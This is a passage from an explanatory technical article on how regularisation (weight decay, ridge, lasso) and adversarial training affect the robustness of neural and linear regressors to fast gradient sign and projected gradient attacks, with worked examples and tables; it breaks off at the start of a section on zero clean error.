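# Why strong regularisation makes neural regressors less sensitive to small input changes, and how fast gradient sign attacks measure it

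## Regressors, weight penalties and the fast gradient sign attack

A regressor is a model that predicts a real number from a list of input features, such as the price of a house from its size and location, or the wear on a ship's turbine from its sensor readings. When the model is a neural network, a small, deliberately chosen change to the features can shift the prediction a lot. Researchers call this an adversarial attack. Most research on these attacks concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, found surprisingly little on regression.

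Regularisation adds a penalty during training to some solutions, however well they fit the data. Practitioners mostly use it to stop a model from memorising noise. A heavily regularised regressor's output also tends to change less when its input changes slightly, so an attacker gains less from an input change of the same size. Explaining why requires a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

### Training with a penalty

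Write w for the weights of the model and f(x) for its prediction on input x. If the correct answer, the target, is y, the squared error is (f(x) − y)², so an error of 2 costs four times as much as an error of 1. Plain training looks for weights that make the average squared error on the training set small. Regularised training minimises this instead:

average squared error + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

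The number λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 0, training minimises only the error on the data, and as λ grows, a large weight must reduce that error more to offset its penalty. The second term can use other penalties, but the sum of squared weights is the classic one. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trace this penalty to Tikhonov's work on ill-posed problems and to ridge regression, which is linear regression with this term added.

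Training proceeds by small steps downhill. Each step computes how fast the objective rises with each weight and moves the weights the other way, by an amount that the learning rate η controls. The penalty adds ηλw to what each step subtracts, and the update becomes

new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w − η × (gradient of the data error with respect to w)

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) gives the same rule for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch at a time. Every step shrinks all the weights by the same fraction, hence the name weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step, so a weight that did not affect the data error would fall to about 37% of its original size in a thousand steps.

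People use "weight decay" both for the penalty in the objective and for shrinking the weights directly at each step. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the two produce identical steps only when λ equals the shrinkage per step divided by the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the two differ under Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the size of its past gradients. If the penalty is in the objective, Adam rescales its effect too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under true decay. Two experiments with the same nominal "weight decay" may therefore have used quite different regularisation.

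### The gradient for training and the gradient for attacking

Like training, an attack follows a gradient of the loss, but it changes the input with the weights fixed rather than the weights with the data fixed.

Take a regressor with one feature and one weight, f(x) = wx, with w = 3. At x = 2 it predicts 6. If the target is 5, the squared error is 1. Raise w slightly and the loss climbs at a rate of 2 × (6 − 5) × 2 = 4, so a training step lowers w. Raise x slightly and the loss climbs at a rate of 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6, so an attacker raises x. For any regressor with squared error the attacker's gradient has the same form:

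gradient of the loss with respect to x = 2 × (f(x) − y) × (input gradient)

The input gradient is the vector of rates at which the prediction changes with each feature. In the example it is 3, whatever the target is. The loss gradient also has the current error as a factor, so it is zero when the prediction is exactly right, however steep the function is there. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) point out in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* that this is a problem for attackers.

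D'Angelo and colleagues report that the norm of a network's Jacobian, its table of derivatives with respect to the weights, falls as the product of learning rate and penalty weight rises. Attacks change the inputs rather than the weights, so this result is not direct evidence that weight decay makes networks less sensitive to input changes.

### Limits on the attacker

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace the input with a different one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore start from a set of allowed perturbations, and any statement about robustness is relative to that set. The two most common limits are ℓ∞, which caps the largest change to any single feature, and ℓ2, which caps the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares). If an attacker changes each of 100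 features by 0.1, the ℓ∞ size is 0.1 and the ℓ2 size is 1. With 10,000 features, the ℓ∞ size is still 0.1 but the ℓ2 size is 10. A fixed ℓ∞ limit therefore allows a larger total change as the number of features grows.

The attack strength, ε, is the ℓ∞ limit on changes to the input. It can be interpreted only if the units of the features are known. Nguyen and Raff normalised every feature before allowing changes of up to 0.1, which is very different from allowing a change of 0.1 square metres on a floor plan or 0.1 on a pixel that runs from 0 to 1.

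Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, measure damage by finding the largest squared error that any change within the limit can produce for each input, then averaging over inputs. When the limit is zero, this average is the ordinary prediction error.

A related quantity, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in the input space, for a stated way of measuring the input change. For f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ it is 7 under ℓ∞ (3 + 4) and 5 under ℓ2 (√(9 + 16)). If the constant is K, no attack of size ε can move the prediction by more than Kε. This bound is guaranteed, but it can be loose at many inputs because the function's steepest point sets K for the whole space. For that reason, Nguyen and Raff prefer a local version, with a different constant around each input, though they concede that it is harder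 to estimate.

### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, for classifiers; the paper appeared at a conference the following year. The attack is one line:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the full ε, however strongly or weakly the loss depends on it.

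The regressor f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ predicts 1 at x = (1, 0.5). If the target is 0.8, the error is 0.2, the loss gradient is 2 × 0.2 × (3, −4) = (1.2, −1.6), and its sign is (+1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the attacked input is (1.1, 0.4), the prediction rises to 1.7, and the squared error grows from 0.04 to 0.81. If the target had been above the prediction, both signs would have flipped and the attack would have lowered the prediction, because FGSM always pushes the prediction further from the target. For linear regressors, FGSM is also the best possible ℓ∞ attack, and the worst absolute error equals the clean absolute error plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights (here 0.2 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.9).

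Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up. If a linear model has n features and the average absolute weight is m, the attack moves the output by εmn. With a thousand features, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the output shifts by 1, though no single weight is large and no feature moves by more than 0.1. People had previously suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was to blame. To argue against this, the paper used a plain logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

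Because a network is not linear, its slope at x may not predict its output well a distance ε away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, addresses this by taking many small sign steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the input back if it leaves the allowed set. In Nguyen and Raff's experiments, FGSM took a single step of 0.1, while PGD took ten steps of 0.025 and stayed within 0.1 of the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and kept reaching nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. FGSM needs less computation than PGD but is weaker, so a model that withstands it may still fail against PGD.

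### What changes when the output is a number

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it moves the input across a decision boundary, but a regressor has no such boundaries, so any shift in its prediction counts as damage, and larger shifts count as more. Counting "successful" attacks on a regressor therefore requires an error threshold, which *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) sets for models of heat and flow in nuclear reactors. It is more natural to report both the clean error, measured on unchanged inputs, and the attacked error, measured on perturbed ones.

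Shrinking the weights affects a regressor differently from a classifier. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) note in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by a positive number leaves its decision boundary unchanged, so every input keeps its label. In a linear regressor such as 3x₁ − 4x₂, halving the weights halves every prediction. The regressor becomes half as sensitive to input changes, but if the original predictions were right, the new ones are wrong. Reducing a regressor's slope always changes its predictions, so robustness and accuracy can trade off directly.

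A more awkward difficulty is that a small change to a regressor's input can change the correct output. A slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, but a house with slightly more floor area has a different value. Suppose the true relation is y = 3x and a regressor has learned it perfectly. Moving x by 0.1 correctly moves the prediction by 0.3, but an evaluation that keeps the original target records an error of 0.3. Nguyen and Raff score attacks this way and admit in a footnote that the assumption of an unchanged target is "not absolutely true". If someone tampers with a turbine's sensor reading, the original target is still right because the turbine is as worn as before. If the feature really changed, part of the measured error is correct behaviour, and a regressor flatter than the true relation gets a better score because it responds too little.

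### Three meanings of "flat"

A function is flat in its input when its input gradient is small almost everywhere. This is the sense of flatness that matters for attacks. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines local flatness similarly, by the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the input in a neighbourhood of an example. Under squared error, however, the gradient of the loss depends on both the slope of the function and the size of the error.

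Much of the literature uses "flatness" to describe the trained solution in weight space, rather than how the function responds to its inputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a flat minimum as a "large region in weight space" where the error stays similarly small, as quoted in *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024). Saether and colleagues found that weight decay slows the growth of the loss's curvature with respect to the weights during training. In one fully connected network, the curvature settled near 80, whereas the usual rule predicts about 100. This does not establish that weight decay makes the function flatter with respect to its inputs.

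The toy model f(x) = a × b × x shows why. The weights a = b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 both give f(x) = x, so they have the same input gradient and the same response to any attack. But at the training point x = 1, y = 1, which both fit perfectly, the largest curvature of the squared error in weight space is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. Opazo (2026) proves in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* a similar result for the last layer of classifiers: adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes no prediction but can make a published flatness measure arbitrarily large.

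A model that predicts the same number for every input has an input gradient of zero, so no attack can change its prediction. It is also useless because it ignores the features, as Nguyen and Raff say of their own penalty's ideal case. Under squared error, the best constant prediction is the average target, and any sensible method has to beat it on clean error before its robustness is worth discussing.

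### The claim

The usual explanation is that a larger penalty weight makes the regressor's weights smaller, which makes the input gradient smaller, which reduces the damage from an attack of a given strength. One can test each of these steps separately.

The middle link is trivial for a linear regressor, since the input gradient is the weight vector. In a network it is the weak point in the argument, because the input gradient comes from products of weights across layers. In the toy case above, two sets of weights give the same slope even though their sums of squares are very different (2 and about 100). The last link also needs care, because the input gradient describes the function at one point and the attack moves the input to another. A small Lipschitz constant would limit how much the output changes between the two points, which a small gradient at the test points alone can't guarantee.

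Early evidence on whether regularisation makes networks less vulnerable to these attacks was mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that generic regularisation such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did little to help. They also tried penalising the absolute weights in a network's first layer. A coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the network stuck above 5% error on its training data, while smaller coefficients did not improve generalisation. Galloway and colleagues thought the field had dismissed weight decay too quickly. They returned to the task of telling 3s from 7s and trained logistic regression with a squared-weight penalty of λ = 3.25. This cut the error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 99% to 64%, but raised the error on unaltered images from 1.6% to about 4%.

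An extreme penalty on the absolute weights, λ = 32, reduced the error under attack to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues were suspicious of this result. They argued that one score at one attack strength does not establish robustness, and recommended testing the whole range of strengths to see how performance declines. For regression, the equivalent is an attack curve, which plots error under attack against the attack strength ε. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports such measurements for a linear model that predicts path loss, the weakening of a radio signal on its way to the receiver, in 5G networks.

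## Linear regression, where the damage can be calculated exactly

A linear regressor has the same input gradient everywhere, its weight vector w, so we can find the most harmful input change with a few lines of algebra instead of a search. In the simplest cases, ridge regression also has a one-line solution. We can then calculate how much a given penalty reduces the damage from a given attack, and how much it reduces accuracy.

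### The worst input change

Let e = f(x) − y be the error on the unchanged input. If an attacker adds dᵢ to feature i, the prediction shifts by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, and the new error is e plus that sum. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the term wᵢdᵢ can't exceed ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches this value when dᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The largest upward shift is therefore ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute weights. Flipping every sign gives an equally large downward shift. The attacker picks whichever moves the prediction away from the target, and the worst absolute error is

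|e| + ε‖w‖₁

FGSM makes exactly this change. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the input is 2e × w, so its sign for feature i is the sign of e times the sign of wᵢ. More steps of PGD can't improve on that. The one exception is when the error is exactly zero, because the gradient is then zero and FGSM doesn't change the input. If a linear regressor fits every training target exactly, running FGSM on its training inputs will show no damage, even though a change of size ε could still produce an error of ε‖w‖₁.

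An ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole input change at ε, instead of capping the change to each feature. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prediction can then shift by at most ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The attacker reaches that bound by changing each feature in proportion to its weight, so the worst absolute error is |e| + ε‖w‖₂. On the earlier regressor 3x₁ − 4x₂ with ε = 0.1, this attack changes the input by (0.06, −0.08) or (−0.06, 0.08), depending on the sign of the error. It adds 0.5 to the absolute error, while FGSM adds 0.7.

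Ribeiro and Schön prove both formulas as cases of one lemma. If the attacker's limit is on the ℓp norm, the damage depends on the dual norm of the weights, ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any norm and to other convex losses, such as the absolute error.

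### From one input to the average

Squaring the worst error and averaging over new inputs gives

attacked risk = clean risk + 2ε‖w‖ × (mean absolute error) + ε²‖w‖²

where "risk" is the usual name for the average squared error on new data, and ‖w‖ is the dual norm that fits the attack. The attack curve of a linear regressor is therefore a parabola in ε. For weak attacks most of the increase comes from the middle term, which multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the clean errors. A penalty typically lowers one and, past some point, raises the other. For strong attacks the last term takes over, and there smaller weights always help.

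The mean absolute error lies between zero and the square root of the clean risk. From this Ribeiro and Schön conclude that the attacked risk is always between 1 and 2 times

clean risk + ε²‖w‖²

The clean risk and a norm of the weights thus determine the attacked risk to within a factor of two. For an ℓ2 attack, ridge regression with λ = ε² minimises the same expression, except that it has to use the average error on the training set in place of the risk. This is the most direct reason to expect ridge regression to help against attacks.

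The same paper gives a slightly tighter upper bound, (√(clean risk) + ε‖w‖)². *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that an attacker can reach this bound exactly if ε limits the root mean square of the changes over the whole data set. Such an attacker can change some inputs more than others, and does the most damage by making larger changes where the error is already large.

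Ribeiro and Schön note that for a nonlinear regressor, replacing ‖w‖ with the Lipschitz constant still gives an upper bound on the attacked risk, but no longer gives a matching lower bound.

### What ridge does to the attack curve

Suppose a target depends on only one feature, with a weight of 2, and the data set also contains 100 irrelevant features. All inputs are independent standard normal variables. Least squares on noisy training data gives the useful feature its correct weight of 2, but gives each irrelevant feature a weight of +0.05 or −0.05.

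The example uses the usual ridge penalty, λ times the sum of squared weights, without the factor of one half in the weight decay objective above. Suppose also that the features are uncorrelated in the training set and each has a mean square of 1. Ridge then multiplies every least-squares weight by 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.25, the weights fall to 1.6 and ±0.04. The clean risk, measured against the true, noiseless output, is 0.4² + 100 × 0.04² = 0.32. Half of it comes from underestimating the useful weight and half from the irrelevant weights. Because the errors are normally distributed, their mean absolute value is √(2 × 0.32/π), or about 0.45. The absolute weights sum to 1.6 + 100 × 0.04 = 5.6, so the risk under FGSM with ε = 0.1 is 0.32 + 2 × 0.1 × 5.6 × 0.45 + 0.56² ≈ 1.14.

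The same calculation gives the rest of the table, which shows average squared error under FGSM.

| Attack strength ε | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.76 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 6.34 | 4.66 | 3.89 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 4 |

Each of the four columns is best at one of these strengths. Least squares is best without an attack, the mild penalty is best between about ε = 0.05 and 0.22, and λ = 1 is best from there to about 0.31. λ = 1 does better than least squares (λ = 0) once ε exceeds about 0.15. Beyond about 0.31, all three regressors do worse than one that ignores the input.

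The best penalty for this problem depends on how strong the attack is. At ε = 0.1, λ = 1 makes the regressor less robust than no penalty (1.76 against 1.30), but at ε = 0.3 it makes the regressor much more robust (3.89 against 6.34). Setting λ = 1 quadruples the clean error and halves the sum of absolute weights, so it helps only when the attack is strong enough for the smaller sum to outweigh the higher clean error.

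These scores use the original target even when the attacker changes the useful feature, so they count correct responses to that change as errors. Even the true function would have an attacked risk of 1 at ε = 0.5. If the attacker can change only the 100 irrelevant features, this effect disappears, and the attacked risk at ε = 0.3 is 3.70 for λ = 0, 2.84 for λ = 0.25 and 2.86 for λ = 1. The penalty still helps, but much less than before, and λ = 1 no longer does better than λ = 0.25.

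### Ridge helps even without noise

The harmful weights in the example came from fitting noise in the training targets. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that ridge does more than undo the effect of that noise. In the paper's setting, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, there are more features than training examples, and a true weight vector of length 1 produces every target exactly. The attacker works under an ℓ2 limit and may move the input only at right angles to the true weights, so the correct output never changes.

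With more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit all the training targets. As λ approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the shortest of them, which is the projection of the true weights onto the space spanned by the training inputs. With twice as many features as examples, this projection keeps about half of the true vector's squared length. It has a component of about 0.5 along the true direction, instead of 1, and a stray component of about 0.5 at right angles to it. The regressor therefore responds too weakly to changes along the true direction and also responds to changes along an irrelevant one, even though the training targets contain no noise.

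Call the shortfall along the true direction a, and the length of the stray component b. The clean risk is a² + b², so both errors count equally. The attacker, however, can only move the input at right angles to the true direction, where b alone determines how far the prediction shifts. The attacked risk is

a² + b² + 2εb√(2/π) × √(a² + b²) + ε²b²

The stray component therefore raises the attacked risk in two ways: it adds ordinary error, and it increases the error an attacker can cause. With a = b = 0.5, the clean risk is 0.50 and the attacked risk at ε = 0.4 is about 0.77.

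Some ridge penalty would shrink all the weights by a fifth if the training inputs all had the same length and lay at right angles to each other. This shrinkage raises the shortfall a to 0.6 and lowers the stray component b to 0.4. The clean risk rises only from 0.50 to 0.52, while the attacked risk falls from 0.77 to 0.73. The clean risk rises so little because it is lowest when there is no penalty, and a curve is nearly level close to its minimum. The first bit of shrinkage therefore barely reduces accuracy, but it reduces the stray component straight away.

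Donhauser and colleagues derive the exact curves for random inputs, in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow together. When the ratio of features to examples is large, increasing λ reduces the orthogonal error faster than it raises the parallel error. The clean risk is lowest as λ goes to zero, but at ε = 0.4 the attacked risk is lowest at a λ clearly above zero. This best λ increases with the number of features per example. Simulations with 1,000 training examples closely matched the formulas.

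They chose the best λ using the true risk, which a practitioner would have to estimate, for instance by cross-validation. They also say that the proof depends on the exact attack formula and so does not extend easily to nonlinear models. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, object that showing one interpolating solution to be fragile does not rule out a more robust one. Their own result covers every regressor that fits noisy targets nearly exactly. It still seems safe to draw the narrower conclusion that some of ridge's benefit against attacks has nothing to do with label noise and would not show up in a test on clean data.

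### Why ridge suits ℓ2 attacks better than FGSM

Ridge penalises the sum of squared weights, ‖w‖₂², but the damage from FGSM depends on ‖w‖₁, the sum of their absolute values. With m features, ‖w‖₁ ranges from ‖w‖₂, when a single feature has all the weight, to √m × ‖w‖₂, when all the weights have the same size. Many small weights can therefore add little to the ridge penalty and still add up to large damage under FGSM.

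In the ridge example, the 100 irrelevant weights of 0.05 raise ‖w‖₂ from 2 to only 2.06, but they raise ‖w‖₁ from 2 to 7. Most of the damage under FGSM therefore comes from weights that contribute about 6% of the ridge penalty. Ridge also shrinks all the weights by the same fraction, so halving the harmful ones also halves the useful one.

The lasso is linear regression with a penalty of λ‖w‖₁. With the same training inputs, it instead moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, λ/2, and stops at zero. At λ = 0.1 the irrelevant weights become zero and the useful one falls from 2 to 1.95. The attacked risk at ε = 0.3 is then about 0.39, whereas no ridge penalty gets it below 3.7. At ε = 0.5 it is about 1.03, close to the true function's attacked risk of 1. The example suits the lasso very well, because only one feature matters and the hundred harmful weights are all the same size.

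The sum of absolute weights can grow without limit while the length ‖w‖₂ stays fixed, as in an example Ribeiro and Schön adapted from earlier work on classifiers. The target y is a standard normal variable, and each of the m features is only weakly related to it, with mean y/√m and variance 1/m given y. A regressor that gives every feature a weight of 1/√m averages away the noise, so its clean risk is 1/m, which goes to zero as features are added. Its length ‖w‖₂ is 1 for every m, but its sum of absolute weights is m × 1/√m = √m.

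With 10,000 features, the clean risk is 0.0001. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.01 shifts the prediction by 0.01 and leaves the risk below 0.0004. FGSM at ε = 0.01 shifts the prediction by 1 and raises the risk to just over 1, about as bad as always predicting zero. These weights are well-behaved by the standard of ridge, and ‖w‖₂ does not reveal how vulnerable they are to FGSM.

The lasso could not fix this example either. For the predictions to follow y with the right slope, the weights must sum to √m, however they are distributed over the features, so ‖w‖₁ must be at least √m. Any penalty that pushes it below √m also makes the regressor respond too weakly to the target. In the ridge example, the ℓ1 norm was large because of weights that served no purpose, but here accuracy requires a large norm.

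How alarming the weak-features example is depends on units. As m grows, each feature shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, while ε stays fixed. At m = 10,000 a typical feature value is about 0.014, so a change of 0.01 is nearly as large as the feature itself. If ε shrank in step with the features, the shift in the prediction would stop growing. Ribeiro and Schön point out that dividing the inputs by some factor and multiplying the weights by it leaves every prediction unchanged, but has the same effect on robustness as multiplying the attack strength by that factor. They argue that well-known examples of high-dimensional fragility, including the one in the original FGSM paper, contain an unstated mismatch of this kind. Even with ε rescaled, though, an attack that moves every feature by a tenth of its noise level would shift the prediction by 0.1, ten times the typical clean error.

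The mismatch also appears with regressors that learn their weights from data. Ribeiro and Schön generated features as noisy readings of a few hidden variables and increased the number of features, scaling the inputs to keep their typical Euclidean length constant. The minimum-norm interpolating solution became steadily more robust to ℓ2 attacks, but its error under ℓ∞ attacks rose in proportion to the number of features. When they instead scaled the inputs by the typical size of the largest feature, the ℓ∞ error stayed roughly constant.

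They then tried penalties, using 100 training examples and the first kind of scaling. With ridge, ‖w‖₁ kept growing as they added features, whatever the penalty weight. With the lasso, it did not keep growing, and the error under ℓ∞ attacks stopped getting worse. Part of the lasso's success came from setting all its weights to zero when the penalty was large enough and there were enough features, which leaves a model that ignores its inputs.

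The resulting rule of thumb is to penalise the dual norm of the attack, which is ‖w‖₁ for FGSM and other ℓ∞ attacks and ‖w‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks. For regressors that interpolate, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the gap between the root of the attacked risk and the root of the clean risk. When the regressor minimises ‖w‖₂ but faces an ℓ∞ attack, their bound grows by a factor of √m, the same factor by which the two norms can differ. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, tested the choice of penalty for linear classifiers trained on attacked examples. Penalising the dual norm gave clear gains when data were scarce, and the choice mattered more as the attacks became stronger. This is indirect evidence for regression because, unlike in classification, shrinking all the weights changes the predictions.

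Ridge still helps against FGSM because shrinking the weights also reduces ‖w‖₁, and the table shows sizeable gains. But it reduces ‖w‖₁ only indirectly, and the more features there are with small weights, the more accuracy it loses for the same protection.

### When training on attacked inputs amounts to ridge or lasso

A more direct approach is adversarial training, which fits the regressor to inputs with worst-case changes already applied. Training a neural network this way requires running an attack at every step, but for a linear regressor the exact formula replaces the attack, and training minimises the average of (|e| + ε‖w‖)² over the training set. Ribeiro and Schön show that this problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

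Multiplying out the square gives the ordinary training error, plus ε²‖w‖², plus a cross term, 2ε‖w‖ times the mean absolute error. Without the cross term, training against ℓ2 attacks would be ridge regression with λ = ε². Ribeiro and colleagues identify conditions under which the cross term makes no real difference: all the targets are positive, every feature averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target in size. Each absolute error is then the target minus the prediction. The predictions average zero because the features do, so the mean absolute error equals the mean target for any such weights.

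Under those conditions the cross term is a fixed number times ‖w‖, so the loss is the training error plus a quantity that rises with ‖w‖. Minimising it gives the same weights as the lasso for ℓ∞ attacks and as ridge for ℓ2 attacks, at some value of λ. The paper gives no formula for converting ε into λ. When the errors have mixed signs the match is only approximate, but it improves with more data if the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. On a standard data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso as ε and λ varied.

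Ridge regression and adversarial training behave differently at very small and very large strengths. The simplest case is a single training example with an input of length 1 and a target of 1. The best weights point along the input, so only their length c has to be chosen. Ridge minimises (1 − c)² + λc², which gives c = 1/(1 + λ). This falls smoothly as λ grows but never reaches zero. Adversarial training under an ℓ2 limit of ε minimises (1 − c) + εc for c between 0 and 1. The best choice is c = 1 when ε is below 1, the same as with no attacker, and c = 0 when ε is above 1.

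Larger data sets show the same abruptness. When there are more features than examples, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training returns the interpolating solution with the smallest dual norm for every ε up to a certain threshold. Ridge only approaches such a solution as λ goes to zero. Adversarial training with a small ε may therefore give the same result as ordinary training that already finds that solution. For larger ε, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, found that all ten weights on the diabetes data drop abruptly to zero at an ℓ2 strength of about 0.3, whereas ridge would have reduced them gradually.

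Adversarial training has one practical advantage over the lasso. The lasso's usual accuracy guarantee requires a λ proportional to the noise level in the targets, which people seldom know. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training, where the right ε depends on the inputs and the number of examples but not on the noise level. Stefansson and colleagues extend this to a family of methods that ranges from adversarial training to a variant of the lasso.

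That guarantee, however, concerns accuracy on clean inputs, and the recommended ε may differ from the one an attacker uses. In the experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues, training at the expected attack strength did not always give the lowest error under attack.

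## What an attack curve measures in a neural regressor

A linear regressor has the same input gradient everywhere, so one formula gives its worst-case error at every attack strength. A neural network's gradient varies between inputs, so measuring its error under attack requires running the attack. FGSM requires the least computation to draw an attack curve because it needs only one gradient per input.

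### The attack, step by step

For a test input x with target y, the attacker first computes the error, or residual, e = f(x) − y. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives the input gradient. FGSM moves each feature by ε in the direction set by the signs of the error and the input gradient, as it does for a linear regressor. The attacker clips any feature outside its valid range to the nearest valid value, runs the regressor on the new input and compares the prediction with the original target.

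A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show how this differs from the linear case:

f(x) = x₁ + 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The unit contributes nothing when x₁ + x₂ is below 1. At x = (0.6, 0.5) it is active, the prediction is 0.8 and the input gradient is (3, 2). If the target is 0.7, the error is +0.1, and FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the input to (0.7, 0.6). The prediction rises to 1.3 and the error to 0.6. If the target is 0.9, the error is −0.1, and FGSM moves the input to (0.5, 0.4). The unit switches off halfway there, so the prediction falls only to 0.5 and the absolute error is 0.4. The input gradient and the size of the clean error are the same in both cases, but the attack increases the absolute error by 0.5 in the first case and by 0.3 in the second.

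Clipping inputs to their allowed range also affects the curve. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and its value is 0.97, an upward step of 0.1 becomes a step of 0.03. As ε grows, more features reach their limits, and the curve levels off even for a linear regressor. Some features can't be changed by small amounts. The 5G data in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* include a line-of-sight feature whose only values are −1, 0 and 1. An attacker who wants realistic records has to leave it unchanged or switch it to another of those values.

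### Reading the curve

Write g for the input gradient at x, and ‖g‖₁ for the sum of its absolute components. For a small input change d, the prediction shifts by about g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …, as it would for a linear regressor with weights g. The linear formula for the worst error therefore carries over approximately:

attacked absolute error ≈ |e| + ε‖g‖₁

This holds only while ε is small. The curve, averaged over the test set, starts at the clean mean absolute error and rises at a rate equal to the average of ‖g‖₁. The errors at ε = 0 and at one very small ε are therefore enough to estimate the regressor's average slope around the data. If a larger penalty flattens the function there, the curve must start less steeply.

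Squared error is harder to interpret, because its initial rise depends on the clean errors as well as the regressor's slopes. If the clean errors are small, the curve starts flat even when those slopes are steep. Many papers report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which has a milder version of the same problem. For a linear regressor with normally distributed errors, the RMSE curve starts at about 80% of the slope it eventually reaches, so it bends upwards slightly even though the function has no curvature.

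At larger ε, the gradient at x no longer predicts the change well, and curvature matters. The next term in the expansion adds ½ε² × (tᵀHt) to the prediction, where H is the matrix of second derivatives and t holds the signs of g. This term has the same sign whether FGSM pushes the prediction up or down. If it is positive, it increases the error caused by an upward push and reduces the error caused by a downward one, much as the hidden unit did in the example. Test errors are often split about evenly between positive and negative, so these contributions partly cancel in the average. The attack curve can therefore be nearly straight even when the model has a lot of curvature at individual inputs. A clear bend, once clipping is ruled out, shows that the model's slopes change within ε of the data.

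### Comparing penalty weights fairly

Suppose a regressor trained with a small λ has a clean mean absolute error of 1.0 and an average ‖g‖₁ of 20. Another, trained with a large λ, has a clean error of 1.5 and an average ‖g‖₁ of 10. As long as the first-order formula holds, their errors are:

| Attack strength ε | Small λ | Large λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.03 | 1.6 (+60%) | 1.8 (+20%) |
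| 0.05 | 2.0 (+100%) | 2.0 (+33%) |
| 0.1 | 3.0 (+200%) | 2.5 (+67%) |

The curves cross at ε = 0.05, which is the difference in clean error divided by the difference in slope. At ε = 0.03 the heavily penalised regressor has a third of the other's relative increase in error and half its absolute increase, but it still makes larger errors under attack. Relative increase favours regressors with a high clean error, because it divides the increase by that error. A fair comparison reports the clean error, the attacked error and both kinds of increase. It also needs several values of ε, because the ranking by attacked error changes at the crossing point. In the ridge example, λ = 1 had a lower attacked error than least squares only above about ε = 0.15.

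The features must have the same scaling in every run. If the units of a feature change, the same ε permits a different physical change. The weight on that feature also has to change to represent the same function, so the same λ penalises that function by a different amount.

Training is also random, so two networks with the same λ but different starting weights can end up with different slopes. Each λ therefore needs several training runs. The crossing point is especially sensitive to this variation. If the slope of 20 in the example varies between 18 and 22 across runs, the crossing point moves between about 0.063 and 0.042.

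### When the clean error is zero

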